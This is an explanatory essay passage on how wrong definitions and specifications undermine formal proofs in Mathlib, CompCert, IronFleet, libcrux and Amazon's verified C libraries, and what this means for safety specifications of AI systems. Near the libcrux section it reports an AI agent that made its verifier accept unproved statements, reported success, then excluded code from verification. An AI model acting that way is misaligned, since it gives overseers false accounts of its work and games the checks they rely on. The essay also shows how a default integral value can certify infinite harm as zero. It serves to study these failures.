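In September a forum user called Mr Proof, alarmed by the discussion, asked whether every Lean theorem of the form "this does not hold for all complex manifolds" had become incorrect, since someone might have proved it with a counterexample that was not actually a manifold. He concluded that one can trust only theorems with simple statements, such as Fermat's. Massot replied that the maintainers would not have accepted such a nonsensical result.

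Recompiling the library gives firmer evidence than Massot's reply, which depends on the maintainers' judgement. When a definition changes, Lean rechecks every proof that uses it, so a proof that treated a counterexample as a manifold would fail if the new definition excludes it. Gouëzel had reported in June that the whole library compiled with the new definition and had no gaps. He did have to restrict one construction, which had let users combine a model with any diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse). Such a map can bend a convex range into one that isn't convex, so the construction now accepts only linear maps, and he renamed it to match. The check covered Mathlib, and a project outside it gets the same check only when its owner updates to the new version.

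Rothgang called the new definition imperfect but better than the old one, and said that adopting it was a conscious decision. The developers can still move convexity into a separate condition if someone who knows complex manifolds with boundary well needs the excluded cases.

### A false alarm about the interval

A year earlier, Rothgang (2024), in *Boundary of [x,y], as a real manifold*, was using another part of Mathlib to try to prove that the boundary of an interval consists of its two endpoints. He came to believe that this was false in Mathlib, and that an interval there had no boundary.

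Rothgang's reasoning was plausible. A point of a manifold is a boundary point if its image under the chart and the model with corners I does not lie in the interior of the range of I. Mathlib defines the half-space as a space in its own right, and seen that way it has no boundary. In the half-line of numbers from 0 upwards, for example, 0 is an interior point because the half-line contains no numbers below 0. He proposed changing the half-space model, but soon found that his change didn't fit the definition of a model with corners.

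Gouëzel explained that the charts lead into H, where every point is interior, but the map I then places H in the vector space E, and the boundary is determined there. For the interval from 0 to 1, E is the whole real line. Every stretch of the line around 0 contains negative numbers, which are outside the range of I, so 0 is a boundary point. The same is true of 1 if the chart near it sends t to 1 − t. The definition was right, and the discussion ended there. In 2025, Mathlib's documentation still gave the half-space as the model for manifolds with boundary.

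A related Mathlib definition, `Boundaryless`, did have a limitation: it required the model's range to be all of E. Yin (2023), in *Boundaryless manifold and interior point*, pointed out that a manifold without boundary can also have a half-space as its model. For instance, an open disc strictly inside the half-plane never touches the edge. Yin suggested requiring instead that every point of the manifold be an interior point. By the time of Rothgang's question in August 2024, Mathlib had such a condition, `BoundarylessManifold`, and it has kept `Boundaryless` as a condition on the model.

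### "Analytic on a set" gets a new meaning

A function is analytic at a point if a convergent power series gives its values nearby. For a long time, Mathlib's `AnalyticOn` required this at every point of a set, and the series had to match the function even at nearby points outside the set. This was a problem for functions such as |x| on the interval from 0 to 1, where it equals x, which is analytic. |x| did not satisfy the old definition because it equals −x just to the left of 0.

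`ContinuousOn` and `DifferentiableOn` depend only on a function's values on the set, but `AnalyticOn` also depended on its values beyond the set. Gouëzel (2024), in *Integrate analytic functions in the smooth hierarchy*, called this difference mostly a historical accident. An analytic function has a natural extension beyond the set, and it had seemed reasonable to require the function to agree with it. When developers tried to define analytic manifolds, they found that this was the wrong notion and added the one they needed as `AnalyticWithinOn`.

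Yury Kudryashov noticed the inconsistent names while reviewing Gouëzel's work in September 2024. Gouëzel first said he wouldn't change them soon, but he changed them five days later, reasoning that waiting would only leave more uses to update. The old `AnalyticOn` became `AnalyticOnNhd`, where "Nhd" stands for neighbourhood, and `AnalyticWithinOn` became `AnalyticOn`. Both concepts now had better names, but `AnalyticOn` no longer meant what it had the week before. The two meanings agree on open sets, such as an interval without its endpoints, so many users would not notice the change.

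### Three ways to get "n times differentiable" wrong

A function is Cⁿ if it has n successive derivatives and all of them are continuous. Gouëzel worked on Mathlib's version of this concept from 2019 to 2025 and describes the work as a series of repairs to design flaws. He explains why three natural definitions fail in a library that must handle functions on subsets, infinite-dimensional spaces and unusual number systems.

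The textbook definition is recursive, with f being Cⁿ if it has a derivative and that derivative is Cⁿ⁻¹. But when restricted to the horizontal axis in the plane, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has many derivatives. Mathlib's derivative function picks one at each point with no guarantee that the choices vary continuously, so nobody could prove that even this simple function is C¹.

The definition could instead require that some well-behaved sequence of derivatives exist on the whole set. Then a function might be Cⁿ near every point of the set without being Cⁿ on the set, because the derivatives that work near one point need not match those that work near another. There is a standard way to blend them in finite-dimensional real spaces, but not in general. Gouëzel solved this by requiring only that suitable derivatives exist near each point.

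The third failure concerns Cω, the usual name for analytic functions. An analytic function should also be C¹, C² and so on, but Gouëzel gives an example that isn't. Let g(x) be the sequence (1, x, x², x³, …) for x between −1 and 1, in a space that contains only combinations of finitely many such power sequences and of sequences that end in zeros. The derivative of g ought to be (0, 1, 2x, 3x², …), but this lies in the space only at x = 0, because no such combination grows like n·xⁿ⁻¹. g has a power series at 0, so it is analytic there, but it isn't differentiable at any other point nearby, so it is not C¹.

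Bourbaki avoids this problem by requiring spaces to be complete, so they have no such gaps. Gouëzel thought requiring completeness would restrict the library too much. Mathlib's definition of Cω instead requires both a function and its derivatives to be analytic, and Mathlib includes a proof that on complete spaces this is equivalent to the function being analytic.

All these repairs took place in Mathlib, but other libraries may have just as many wrong definitions. Mathlib's developers argue about definitions in a public archive, so their mistakes are easier to find. The proof of 1 = 0 in Isabelle that Paulson recounts had a different cause, a fault in the program that checks definitions.

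### Changing a definition that people already use

In the talk abstract *Redoing definitions in the Lean Mathematical Library*, Baanen (2025) observes that mathematicians can switch freely between several definitions of the real numbers, but must choose one and stick with it when working on a computer. Developers who chose a bad definition have three main ways to repair it.

A library's developers can change the definition in place and keep its name, as Mathlib's did for models with corners. Everyone who updates then gets the correction, but the developers have to fix everything that depends on the definition at the same time. When Gouëzel added analytic functions to `ContDiff`, Mathlib's name for Cⁿ functions, he spent more than two months on preparatory changes, one of which, he admitted, temporarily made Mathlib worse. The final change still added 895 lines and removed 630, and he couldn't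 split it up any further.

Maintainers can also leave the definition alone and offer the missing condition separately. Mathlib does this with Hausdorff and second countable, two properties that many textbooks include in the definition of a manifold to exclude certain pathological spaces. Theorems that need these properties include them as hypotheses. This approach changes no existing statements and keeps the generality for those who want it. Gouëzel objected to it in the case of convexity because users would have to type one more condition every time, although all the standard examples satisfy it. Someone who forgets the condition also gets the over-general concept without any warning.

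The third way is to introduce a new name and retire the old one. Mathlib marks the old name as deprecated. It still works, with its old meaning, but Lean warns anyone who uses it and gives the replacement. For example, `ModelWithCorners.of_convex_range` has been a deprecated alias of `ofConvexRange` since December 2025. A larger change merged smooth and analytic manifolds, which had been separate concepts. Gouëzel (2024) proposed combining them under a new name in *Extend manifold smoothness*, and the combined definition is now `IsManifold`.

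When a concept's meaning has to change, a new name is the safest choice, because old statements then either keep their meaning or stop compiling. `AnalyticOn` lost much of this protection when its name was immediately reused for another concept. Changing a definition in place makes sense when the new version excludes only cases that nobody meant to include, as with the snowflake.

### When the wording stays and the meaning changes

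Changing a definition in place can make a theorem stronger or weaker without changing the theorem's text. The effect depends on where the definition appears in the theorem, as in the pentagon example. If the theorem gets stronger, its old proof often fails, so the owner finds out. The old proof often still works when the theorem gets weaker, and then Lean reports no error. The theorem is still true, but it no longer covers everything its author intended.

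The 2024 change to `ContDiff` could have this effect. Mathlib writes `ContDiff ℝ n f` for "f is Cⁿ over the real numbers". Before the change, n was a natural number or ∞, and `⊤`, the symbol for the largest element of a type, meant ∞. Gouëzel added ω above ∞, so `⊤` in the new type of exponents is ω, according to Mathlib's documentation after the change.

Suppose a project outside Mathlib contains a theorem about every function f with `ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f`. Before the change, the theorem covered all infinitely differentiable functions, and afterwards only analytic ones. It no longer covers, for example, the function that equals e^(−1/x) for positive x and 0 everywhere else. This function has derivatives of every order, all equal to 0 at x = 0, so its power series there is 0 everywhere. But the function is positive for every x > 0, so it isn't analytic. The theorem's proof may well still check,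 since analytic functions are also infinitely differentiable.

An earlier version of Mathlib's documentation described the symbol ω as the exponent for analytic functions, with a note that this was not implemented yet and that ω meant the same as ordinary smoothness. A statement that used ω then would have been about smooth functions, but the same statement would now be about analytic functions.

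In December 2024, a few days after the change, Michael Stoll reported a problem that was much easier to notice. A proof in one of his projects stopped compiling when he updated Mathlib. Lean no longer treated the exponent 2 as 1 + 1 where he used it, and the theorem he relied on had gained an extra clause about analytic functions. He had working code again within about two hours. Kudryashov traced the problem with 2 to a generalization he had suggested during review, rather than to the new exponent itself.

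Mathlib uses one `⊤` as the exponent for infinitely differentiable functions and another for analytic ones. Its developers have tried to limit the confusion by putting `infty` or `omega` in the names of theorems about these exponents, but they haven't changed the exponents themselves. *RFC* (Eltschig, February 2026) proposed a shorter notation for the exponents' type and kept both uses of `⊤`.

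## Wrong specifications found in verified software

A proof about a program relies on a specification of what the program should do, a model of the processor and network it uses, and often axioms that the developers assumed without proof. Researchers have found mistakes in all three in verified software. They found even more bugs in the unverified code around the verified parts, but those often show up when the program runs. A wrong specification is harder to notice because the program may still work well.

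### Specifications that leave something out

FrodoKEM is a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. One step writes a random message into a grid of 64 numbers. In FrodoKEM's three parameter sets, from smallest to largest, the message has 128, 192 and 256 bits, so each number carries two, three and four bits respectively.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an implementation that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada for formal proof. Its encoder mistakenly always used two bits. The verifier, GNATprove, did not detect the mistake. It proved all 49,280 proof obligations, the separate statements into which it divides its proofs, across the whole project, which also included AES encryption and several network protocols. The encoder also passed the known-answer tests for the smallest parameter set, which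 compare a program's output with official results. Only the tests for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

Philipp's table of results suggests that no formal specification described what the encoder should compute, although he presents the case as a correct proof of a wrong specification. For FrodoKEM, GNATprove had proved only that the code could not fail while running, for example by reading past the end of an array, so the proof did not rule out a wrong encoder.

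The project's code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, had a similar gap. The SSH standard derives each key by hashing a shared secret K, a hash H of the opening handshake, a letter X that tells the keys apart, and a session identifier, in that order. The agent swapped H and X. The handshake still succeeded because it needs only H, but the first encrypted packet failed when the other side was OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have computed the same wrong keys and communicated successfully.

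Human developers also leave things out of specifications. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and eleven were in or around the layer that connects the verified code to the disk and network. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no mistakes in the protocols themselves, which are hard to implement.

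IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. If a client asks to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the request twice, the counter should go up by only 1. IronFleet's code did filter out duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the filter off, the program still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not guarantee that duplicate requests are filtered, and said they had known this. The specification was supposed to express linearizability, which means roughly that several servers behave like a single server handling one request at a time. The developers understood this not to include filtering duplicates, which an application could do itself. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the omission as a bug because applications generally expect this guarantee. The developers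 kept the specification and added a comment about what it does not cover. A later proof that needs the guarantee would fail without it, so the comment mainly helps people who would otherwise infer the guarantee from the word "linearizability".

The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. One user stores a photo and then a post that reads "Uploaded". Anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo, and Chapar verifies this by exploring the possible orders of events. The program checks that the post reads "Uploaded", fetches the photo, and should then report a fault if the photo is missing. Instead it tested whether the post was empty, which was impossible at that point, so it could never report a fault. Chapar's developers corrected the bug.

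### A wrong model of the machine

CompCert is a compiler that translates programs in the language C into instructions for a processor. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original, provided the original does nothing that C leaves undefined. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) analysed what this proof assumes. They covered the official releases and two extended versions, one of which they had helped to develop, and drew on the record of past fixes.

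Monniaux and Boulmé give no total for the problems they found, but none were in the verified parts. Most were in the unverified code that produces the final instructions. Several were in the formal description of the instructions, which partly determines what the correctness theorem means.

CompCert uses pseudo-instructions, such as one that copies a block of memory, that each stand for a sequence of real instructions. An unverified program later replaces each pseudo-instruction with its sequence, which may use some of the processor's registers (small storage slots) for intermediate results. CompCert's specification therefore lists the registers that each pseudo-instruction overwrites. Some of these lists were incomplete for ARM, AArch64 and RISC-V processors.

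In some cases the missing register was the one that holds the return address, the place where the program continues when the current function ends. Monniaux and Boulmé explain what would happen if someone added a common optimization, in which a function that calls no other function leaves its return address in the register instead of saving it in memory:

1. The program calls such a function, and the processor puts the return address in the register.
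2. The function uses the pseudo-instruction. According to the specification, the register still holds the return address afterwards.
3. The real instructions overwrite the register.
4. The function ends, and the processor jumps to whatever address the register now contains.

The optimization would have a complete and correct proof, because step 3 never happens in the specification. CompCert did not use this optimization on the affected processors and kept nothing it needed later in the unlisted registers, so the error seems never to have produced a wrong program. Fixes to the lists have since gone into CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé attribute such faults partly to the difficulty of keeping the specification consistent by hand with the program that expands the pseudo-instructions, which is in a separate file.

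Another fault was in the version of CompCert for the KVX processor. The KVX has a special instruction for reading memory that returns 0 if the address is invalid, where an ordinary read would stop the program. CompCert's model of this instruction also returned 0 for invalid addresses, but it counted more addresses as invalid. In CompCert, an address just past the end of a variable's memory is invalid. The processor manages memory in larger pages, so it may treat the same address as valid and return whatever is stored there.

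An optimization that replaced such a read with 0 could have had a valid proof, even though the real program might have read a 7. Unlike Mathlib's 1/0 = 0, this default value could contradict a real answer, because the processor does return a value. The developers changed the model's result to "undefined", which allows any value.

CompCert also assumes that a program's request for more memory always succeeds. In theory, a verified optimization could therefore remove the check for failure that careful programmers include, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimization that does this.

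A model of the network can be wrong as well. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchange updates over UDP, which can deliver the same packet twice. Fonseca and colleagues used a duplicate packet to overwrite a newer value with an older one, breaking the guarantee that Chapar's proof was supposed to provide. They classify this as a bug in the unverified code, which should have discarded the duplicate. One could just as well blame the assumption about the network, which would raise their count of specification bugs from two to three.

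### Errors in a cryptographic library

The most disputed cases come from libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and the other four were in specifications and proofs written in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

Three of these four concern ML-KEM, a US standard with the same purpose as FrodoKEM. Two were in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM, and one was in a proof. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits each. To decompress a number y, one multiplies it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Integer division always rounds down, so programs first add half the divisor:

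`(3329 * y + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d`

The specification of decompression in libcrux added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down, and is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), an article from Kobeissi's company, concludes that whoever wrote the specification used the same constant for both operations. With d = 1, the specification turned 0 into 832 instead of 0, and 1 into 2496 instead of 1665. ML-KEM uses five values of d. The specification was wrong for every input at 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for only 640 of the 2,048 inputs at 11, where the article claims that it was also wrong for every input.

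The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM puts polynomials into a transformed form in which they are quick to multiply, and the product must be converted back before it can be added to ordinary polynomials. The specification omitted this conversion in one of two similar formulas, so it added polynomials in transformed form to polynomials in ordinary form. The specification of decryption, thirty lines further down, included the conversion.

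In both cases, libcrux's code was right and the specification was wrong, so checking the proofs that the code met the specification would have exposed the error. But Cryspen's build settings made F* accept those proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched a wrong definition. No proof could have shown that, because the code and the specification give different results.

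A false assumption can remove even this protection. The third error Kobeissi reported was in a lemma about a function that reads 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4095. The lemma stated that these numbers all fit in a single bit, apparently because someone had copied it from the 1-bit version. By default, F* accepted the lemma without checking it, so it worked like an axiom. Anyone who applied it to data containing the number 5 could prove that 5 is less than 2, and from this contradiction prove anything else, including that correct code meets a wrong specification.

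The fourth error was in a specification used for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that the error made the axioms about certain processor instructions false.

AI agents also assume things they cannot prove. In Philipp's project, an agent failed to prove some obligations about its first version of ML-KEM, used a command that makes GNATprove accept statements without proof, and reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, Philipp forbade this in the agent's instructions, but the agent then began excluding code from verification in many places. He could not ban that entirely, because some code, such as the part that communicates with the operating system, has to stay outside the proof.

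### What the maintainers answered

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, added the ML-KEM specification in August 2024, according to Symbolic Software. On February 12, 2026, a week after Kobeissi's first findings, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and that he would be very interested in one. Symbolic Software published two errors in the ML-KEM specification later that day in response. The errors refute his claim if a specification counts as verified code, as Symbolic Software thinks it does. They did not affect anyone's encryption.

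Bhargavan stresses that Cryspen has not verified all of libcrux, and that the library's documentation lists what Cryspen has proved for each part. He asks reviewers for patience while the company investigates their reports. He also writes that every proposed change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it. But Symbolic Software, which itself sells security services, found that none of the project's automated checks turned on verification for the modules marked as slow. One of these modules contained the false lemma, although a status page listed the module as fully verified. Symbolic Software is more convincing on this point because it names the exact setting, which anyone can look up in the public code.

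Bhargavan's post also discusses HACL*, an older library he helped build, which has 245,000 lines of verified F*. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, and both times they had to change the code as well as the proofs. So the code had probably been correctly proved to match a wrong specification, which is more dangerous than the ML-KEM errors. Bhargavan adds that users more often found bugs in the library's unverified code.

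Kobeissi compared Cryspen's libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but large differences in how clearly the two projects documented their limits and whether they routinely ran their proofs.

### The Rust standard library

A much larger project found no new memory-safety vulnerability in the standard library of the programming language Rust. Rust prevents many memory errors automatically, but the library contains about 7,500 functions marked `unsafe`, for which programmers have to prevent such errors themselves. In November 2024, the project began offering rewards for proofs that the library's functions cannot cause undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kani, one of the project's four verification tools, verified 11,970 of about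 34,000 functions with automatically generated proofs.

It did turn up errors in the descriptions of functions. Some functions lacked the `unsafe` marker, which warns callers that they must meet certain conditions. Some comments about safety were incorrect, and some documentation was wrong about when a function stops with an error. Cook and colleagues credit writing formal specifications, which forces people to state requirements precisely. Rust's maintainers fixed all these errors. They also fixed some operations that shifted bits incorrectly, a bug that contributors had found with randomized tests rather than a proof.

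These results don't show that specifications for Rust are more reliable than others. Of the 11,970 functions, 11,675 had no specification of their own. Kani checked them for a fixed list of dangerous behaviours, so people had written few definitions that could be wrong. The list itself omits data races, in which two parts of a program access the same memory at the same time without coordination.

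The functions that passed included 622 `unsafe` ones for which nobody had stated any conditions. Cook and colleagues cannot yet tell whether these are harmless or Kani doesn't check for the relevant danger. In three years, the library's developers had already reported more than 74 ways to cause undefined behaviour from supposedly safe code.

### Why the counts give no error rate

Specifications contained 2 of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems and 4 of the 13 in Cryspen's libraries, if the false lemma is included. These fractions are hard to compare because they depend on where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues say that they may have missed bugs in parts they examined less closely. In March, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) put the number of vulnerabilities Symbolic Software had published at eleven, and then examined more of Cryspen's programs. By April, *The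 Verification Facade* (2026), also from Symbolic Software, put the number at sixteen.

Counts of known errors leave out faults that nobody has looked for. The two errors in the ML-KEM specification were in a public file for a year and a half, and a list of its known errors could have been empty all that time. Bhargavan's statement that nobody had found a bug in the verified code was compatible with any number of wrong specifications. Wrong specifications are also less likely than ordinary bugs to be found by accident. The missing registers in CompCert and the missing guarantee in IronFleet caused no known failures, and researchers found the gap in IronFleet only by examining the specification.

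The reports also omit how many definitions the researchers checked and found correct, and the researchers did not choose their projects at random. Estimating how often specifications are wrong would require drawing a random sample, checking every definition in it against its intended meaning, and publishing the correct ones along with the faulty ones.

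## How a wrong definition reaches a safety specification

Even without a reliable error rate, we can work out how a given error changes a theorem. Allowing pentagons with sides of length zero strengthened one claim and weakened another, depending on where the word "pentagon" appeared in the claim. The same reasoning applies to every definition in a safety specification.

### Hypothesis or conclusion

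Let D be the concept people have in mind and D′ the library's definition of it. Suppose D′ is too permissive, so everything that satisfies D also satisfies D′, but some other things do too. What follows depends on which side of the theorem D′ is on:

- In the hypothesis: D implies D′, and the theorem shows that D′ implies C. Therefore D implies C.
- In the conclusion: D implies D′, and the theorem shows that H implies D′. Whether H implies D remains open.

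If D′ is too restrictive, then D′ implies D, and the effects are reversed. A proof that H implies D′ also proves that H implies D, but a proof that D′ implies C does not cover anything that satisfies D but not D′.

| The library's definition is | In the hypothesis | In the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| too permissive | the theorem covers all intended cases and more | the guarantee is weaker than it reads |
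| too restrictive | the theorem omits some intended cases | the guarantee is stronger than it reads |

As with changes to an existing definition, a failed proof can reveal the harmless errors, but the harmful ones make the theorem easier to prove, so they don't cause the proof to fail.

Many safety claims have the form "if the environment satisfies A, the system satisfies Safe". The guarantee still holds if A is too permissive or Safe is too restrictive. In the guaranteed safe AI proposal, the world model belongs to A and the safety specification is Safe. A world model that allows impossible events makes the proof harder but keeps the guarantee. One that omits real events, as CompCert's incomplete register lists did, can make the guarantee worthless.

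The same wrong definition can be harmful in the conclusion, Safe, and harmless in the hypothesis, A. Suppose a specification claims that if every person in a warehouse wears a radio tag, the robot never touches a person, and the library defines a person as a moving object at least 1.2 metres tall. This definition is too restrictive because it excludes a crouching worker, but it makes "never touches a person" too permissive, because a robot that hits that worker still satisfies it. "Every person wears a tag" also becomes easier to satisfy, which does no harm in a hypothesis. A reader therefore has to check whether A or Safe as a whole has become easier to satisfy.

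### An infinite expected harm certified as zero

In a constructed example, developers have to prove that their AI system's expected harm per day, in some unit, is at most 0.01. Their system causes harm of 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which means 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1. Each outcome contributes 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 to the expected harm, which is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or infinite.

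The developers write the specification with Mathlib's ordinary integral, where P is the probability distribution and ω stands for what happens that day:

`∫ ω, harm ω ∂P ≤ 1 / 100`

The proof takes three steps:

1. The expected harm is infinite, so the function `harm` is not integrable.
2. The library's integral returns the default value 0 for any function that is not integrable.
3. 0 is at most 1/100.

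The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the harm on any day is at least 2, which is 200 times the certified average.

The system would lose its certificate if it were made safer. Suppose engineers add a device that caps the harm at 1,024. The outcomes up to n = 10 each still contribute 1 to the expected harm. Later outcomes have a combined probability of 1/1,024 and now cause a harm of 1,024, so together they contribute 1 more. The expected harm falls from infinity to 11. Since the integral now exists, the library returns 11, and the proof fails. Anyone who tries designs until one passes would end up leaving out the cap.

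One repair is to require integrability as well:

`Integrable harm P ∧ ∫ ω, harm ω ∂P ≤ 1 / 100`

The developers now have to prove that the harm is integrable and that its expected value is at most 0.01, and they can't prove the first. Integrability has to be in the conclusion. If they made it a hypothesis, the theorem would read "if the harm is integrable, its expected value is at most 0.01", which is vacuously true for this system because the harm isn't integrable.

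Another repair is to use an integral that can take the value infinity. Mathlib has one, written `∫⁻`, for functions whose values are never negative:

`∫⁻ ω, ENNReal.ofReal (harm ω) ∂P ≤ 1 / 100`

`ENNReal.ofReal` converts real numbers to a type that includes ∞. The left side is now ∞, so the statement is false. This version is better for a shared definition of expected harm because its users don't have to remember an extra condition. But they can still undo the repair by converting the result back to a real number, since Mathlib's conversion turns ∞ into 0.

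The default value 0 is dangerous here because the specification sets an upper limit. If it instead required an expected benefit of at least 5, a non-integrable benefit would count as 0, and the proof would fail.

### The byte buffer in Amazon's library

None of the failures documented in Mathlib, IronFleet, CompCert, libcrux or Amazon's code involved the safety specification of a deployed AI system. That is weak evidence of safety, because Dalrymple and colleagues describe a research programme, and few of the specifications they propose may exist yet. The claim that a library's error could spread to such a specification is an inference from mathematics and from ordinary software, where Amazon's aws-c-common shows how far an error can spread.

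This library provides basic data structures for other Amazon C software, including an encryption toolkit. Chong, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow*, report that one full-time engineer and two interns specified and verified 171 of its functions in 24 weeks. They used CBMC, a program that searches for any input that makes C code violate a stated condition. The verified functions account for 98 percent of the encryption toolkit's calls to the library. The team also found and fixed 83 issues.

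Amazon's engineers wrote the specifications in C, as conditions that a function requires beforehand and guarantees afterwards. Developers could read them easily and use them in ordinary tests too. One such condition described a valid byte buffer, which consists of a pointer to some memory, a length (how many bytes are in use) and a capacity (how many are reserved). The memory should be writable up to the full capacity, but the condition contained this:

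`AWS_MEM_IS_WRITABLE(buf->buffer, buf->len)`

The definition should have used `capacity` instead of `len`. As written, it accepted a buffer with length 0, capacity 16 and no memory as valid. A function that looked for free space in this buffer would find room for 16 bytes and write to memory that wasn't there.

Priya, Zhou and colleagues discovered the error, which had been in the code for at least two years (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). They had spent a year adapting the library's proofs to other tools. All 169 proofs, covering more than 20,000 lines of code, ran on SeaHorn, a tool similar to CBMC, and 153 ran on KLEE, which works differently.

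Proofs assumed that a function received valid buffers and showed that it left them valid, so the wrong definition of "valid" was in both the hypotheses and the conclusions. The permissive definition did no harm in the hypothesis, but in the conclusion it allowed a function to leave behind a buffer without memory. The library's tests used the same definition and could not expose the error, because every correct buffer also meets the weaker condition.

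The wrong definition was too permissive. Priya and colleagues showed that the library's own functions can turn a buffer that meets it into one that doesn't, so some proofs should have failed. They passed because other assumptions were too restrictive. These assumptions ensured that the buffer always had memory, which excluded the buffers on which the right and wrong definitions disagree.

Priya and colleagues found the error through `malloc`, the function that C programs call to request memory, which returns none if the request fails. They first assumed that it never fails, and noticed that this made some of the final checks unreachable. When they allowed it to fail, one of the proofs broke, and the counterexample led them to the wrong definition.

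### A stub that hid another error

Amazon's engineers had also verified a function that deletes some of the entries in a hash table, a structure for looking up entries quickly. To keep the proof manageable, they replaced the deletion function it calls with a specification stub. The real deletion function lowers the table's count of entries by 1, but the stub left the count unchanged. The proof therefore relied on a false assumption, that the real function behaves as the stub specifies.

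When Priya and colleagues restored the real functions, the count could fall below zero. The proof started from an arbitrary table, and nobody had required its count to match its number of entries. For example, a table could have five entries but a count of 3, and deleting all five would give a count of −2. The stub had hidden the omission because it never lowered the count.

They found six errors in specifications altogether:

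| Error | Where it was | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A byte buffer needs memory only for its length | hypothesis and conclusion | guarantee too weak |
| An empty string and an empty buffer count as different | conclusion | check too strict, so correct code could fail |
| The check for overflow in multiplication tests addition | conclusion | correct only for the inputs allowed |
| A condition has "and" where it needs "or" | before a final check | the check never ran |
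| The proof uses the validity condition for another kind of string | hypothesis | assumption weaker than intended |
| Deleting an entry leaves the count unchanged | stub | hid a missing condition |

Priya and colleagues write that they found no new bugs in the library itself, although their appendix lists a seventh fault, in a library function that breaks one of C's rules about memory access. They don't know whether this fault affects running software or how many errors remain in the specifications.

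After Priya and colleagues reported the byte-buffer error, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs, including those for related libraries. The reviewers found and fixed numerous further problems, but Priya and colleagues don't say how many. Much of the spread came from the way the proofs modelled `malloc`, rather than from one line of code. *Proof assumptions*, a guide for CBMC users, lists memory allocation and simplified versions of functions as the two most common sources of assumptions in proofs. The byte buffer is an example of a problem with the first, and the hash table of a problem with the second.

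Proofs for FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, had a similar hidden assumption. In *Modify CBMC proofs to make assumptions about malloc explicit*, Tuttle and Kanhere changed 12 files that assumed memory requests would succeed. Tuttle works at Amazon and co-wrote the report by Chong and colleagues, but he and Kanhere don't mention the audit, so any connection between it and their change is a guess. The proofs now state the assumption, so readers can see that they still don't cover failed requests.

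### Why reuse concentrates the risk

Sharing a definition usually reduces the chance of an error but increases the damage an error does. Suppose ten teams each need a definition of harm for a guarantee, and any definition has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If the teams write their own and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one definition is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If they all use the same definition, the chance is 5 percent, but an error makes all ten guarantees faulty. The average number of faulty guarantees is 0.5 in both cases.

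Sharing a definition is a poor choice for safety systems that are supposed to back each other up. Two systems with separate definitions would both have a wrong one in 0.25 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent if they shared a definition. A second proof assistant or an independent team doesn't help if it starts from the same definition.

Amazon's fix for the overflow check shows that such agreement can mean little. The function multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large. The original proof tested whether their sum was too large. Because CBMC was slow, the engineers had restricted one of the numbers to 0 or the largest possible value. The wrong test happens to work for those values, so the proof passed. The proof would have failed for 2³² × 2³², where the product is too large but the sum is not. Amazon replaced the test with CBMC's built-in check for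 multiplication. But when the library is compiled for CBMC, the function also uses that built-in check, so, as Priya and colleagues point out, the corrected proof no longer examines any code that the library actually runs.

DeMillo and Lipton, computer scientists who have criticized formal program verification since 1979, argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that a small defect in a shared library can have an arbitrarily large effect on later work. They call this danger a "Single Point of Collapse". They fear that AI systems will add millions of proofs nobody reads, and that one false axiom among them could make every statement provable. They are right about axioms, but a wrong definition misleads only people who rely on theorems whose statements depend on it. That could still be a lot of people if many safety specifications use the library.

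The main benefit of sharing a definition is that one correction can reach everyone who uses it. Amazon's engineers had to correct the byte-buffer condition in only one place, whereas with ten separate copies someone would have had to find and correct each one. When Mathlib's developers repaired models with corners, they likewise excluded the fractal manifold for all users at once. A project doesn't benefit from the repair if it stays on an old version or has copied the definition into its own files.

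Having many users also makes an error more likely to be noticed, though the Amazon case suggests that this helps less than one might hope. The error lasted at least two years even though the library had tests, 29 proofs about byte buffers, and developers who read the specifications. Most of these uses probably could not reveal the error, because the buffers in them had memory. Priya and colleagues found it by changing an assumption that the earlier proofs shared. A few people who use a definition in a new way may be more likely to find an error than hundreds who use it in the same way.

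### Provers that take the easy route

An automated prover searches for any proof the kernel will accept. If the shortest proof relies on a gap in a definition, the prover may find that proof without any intent to cheat.

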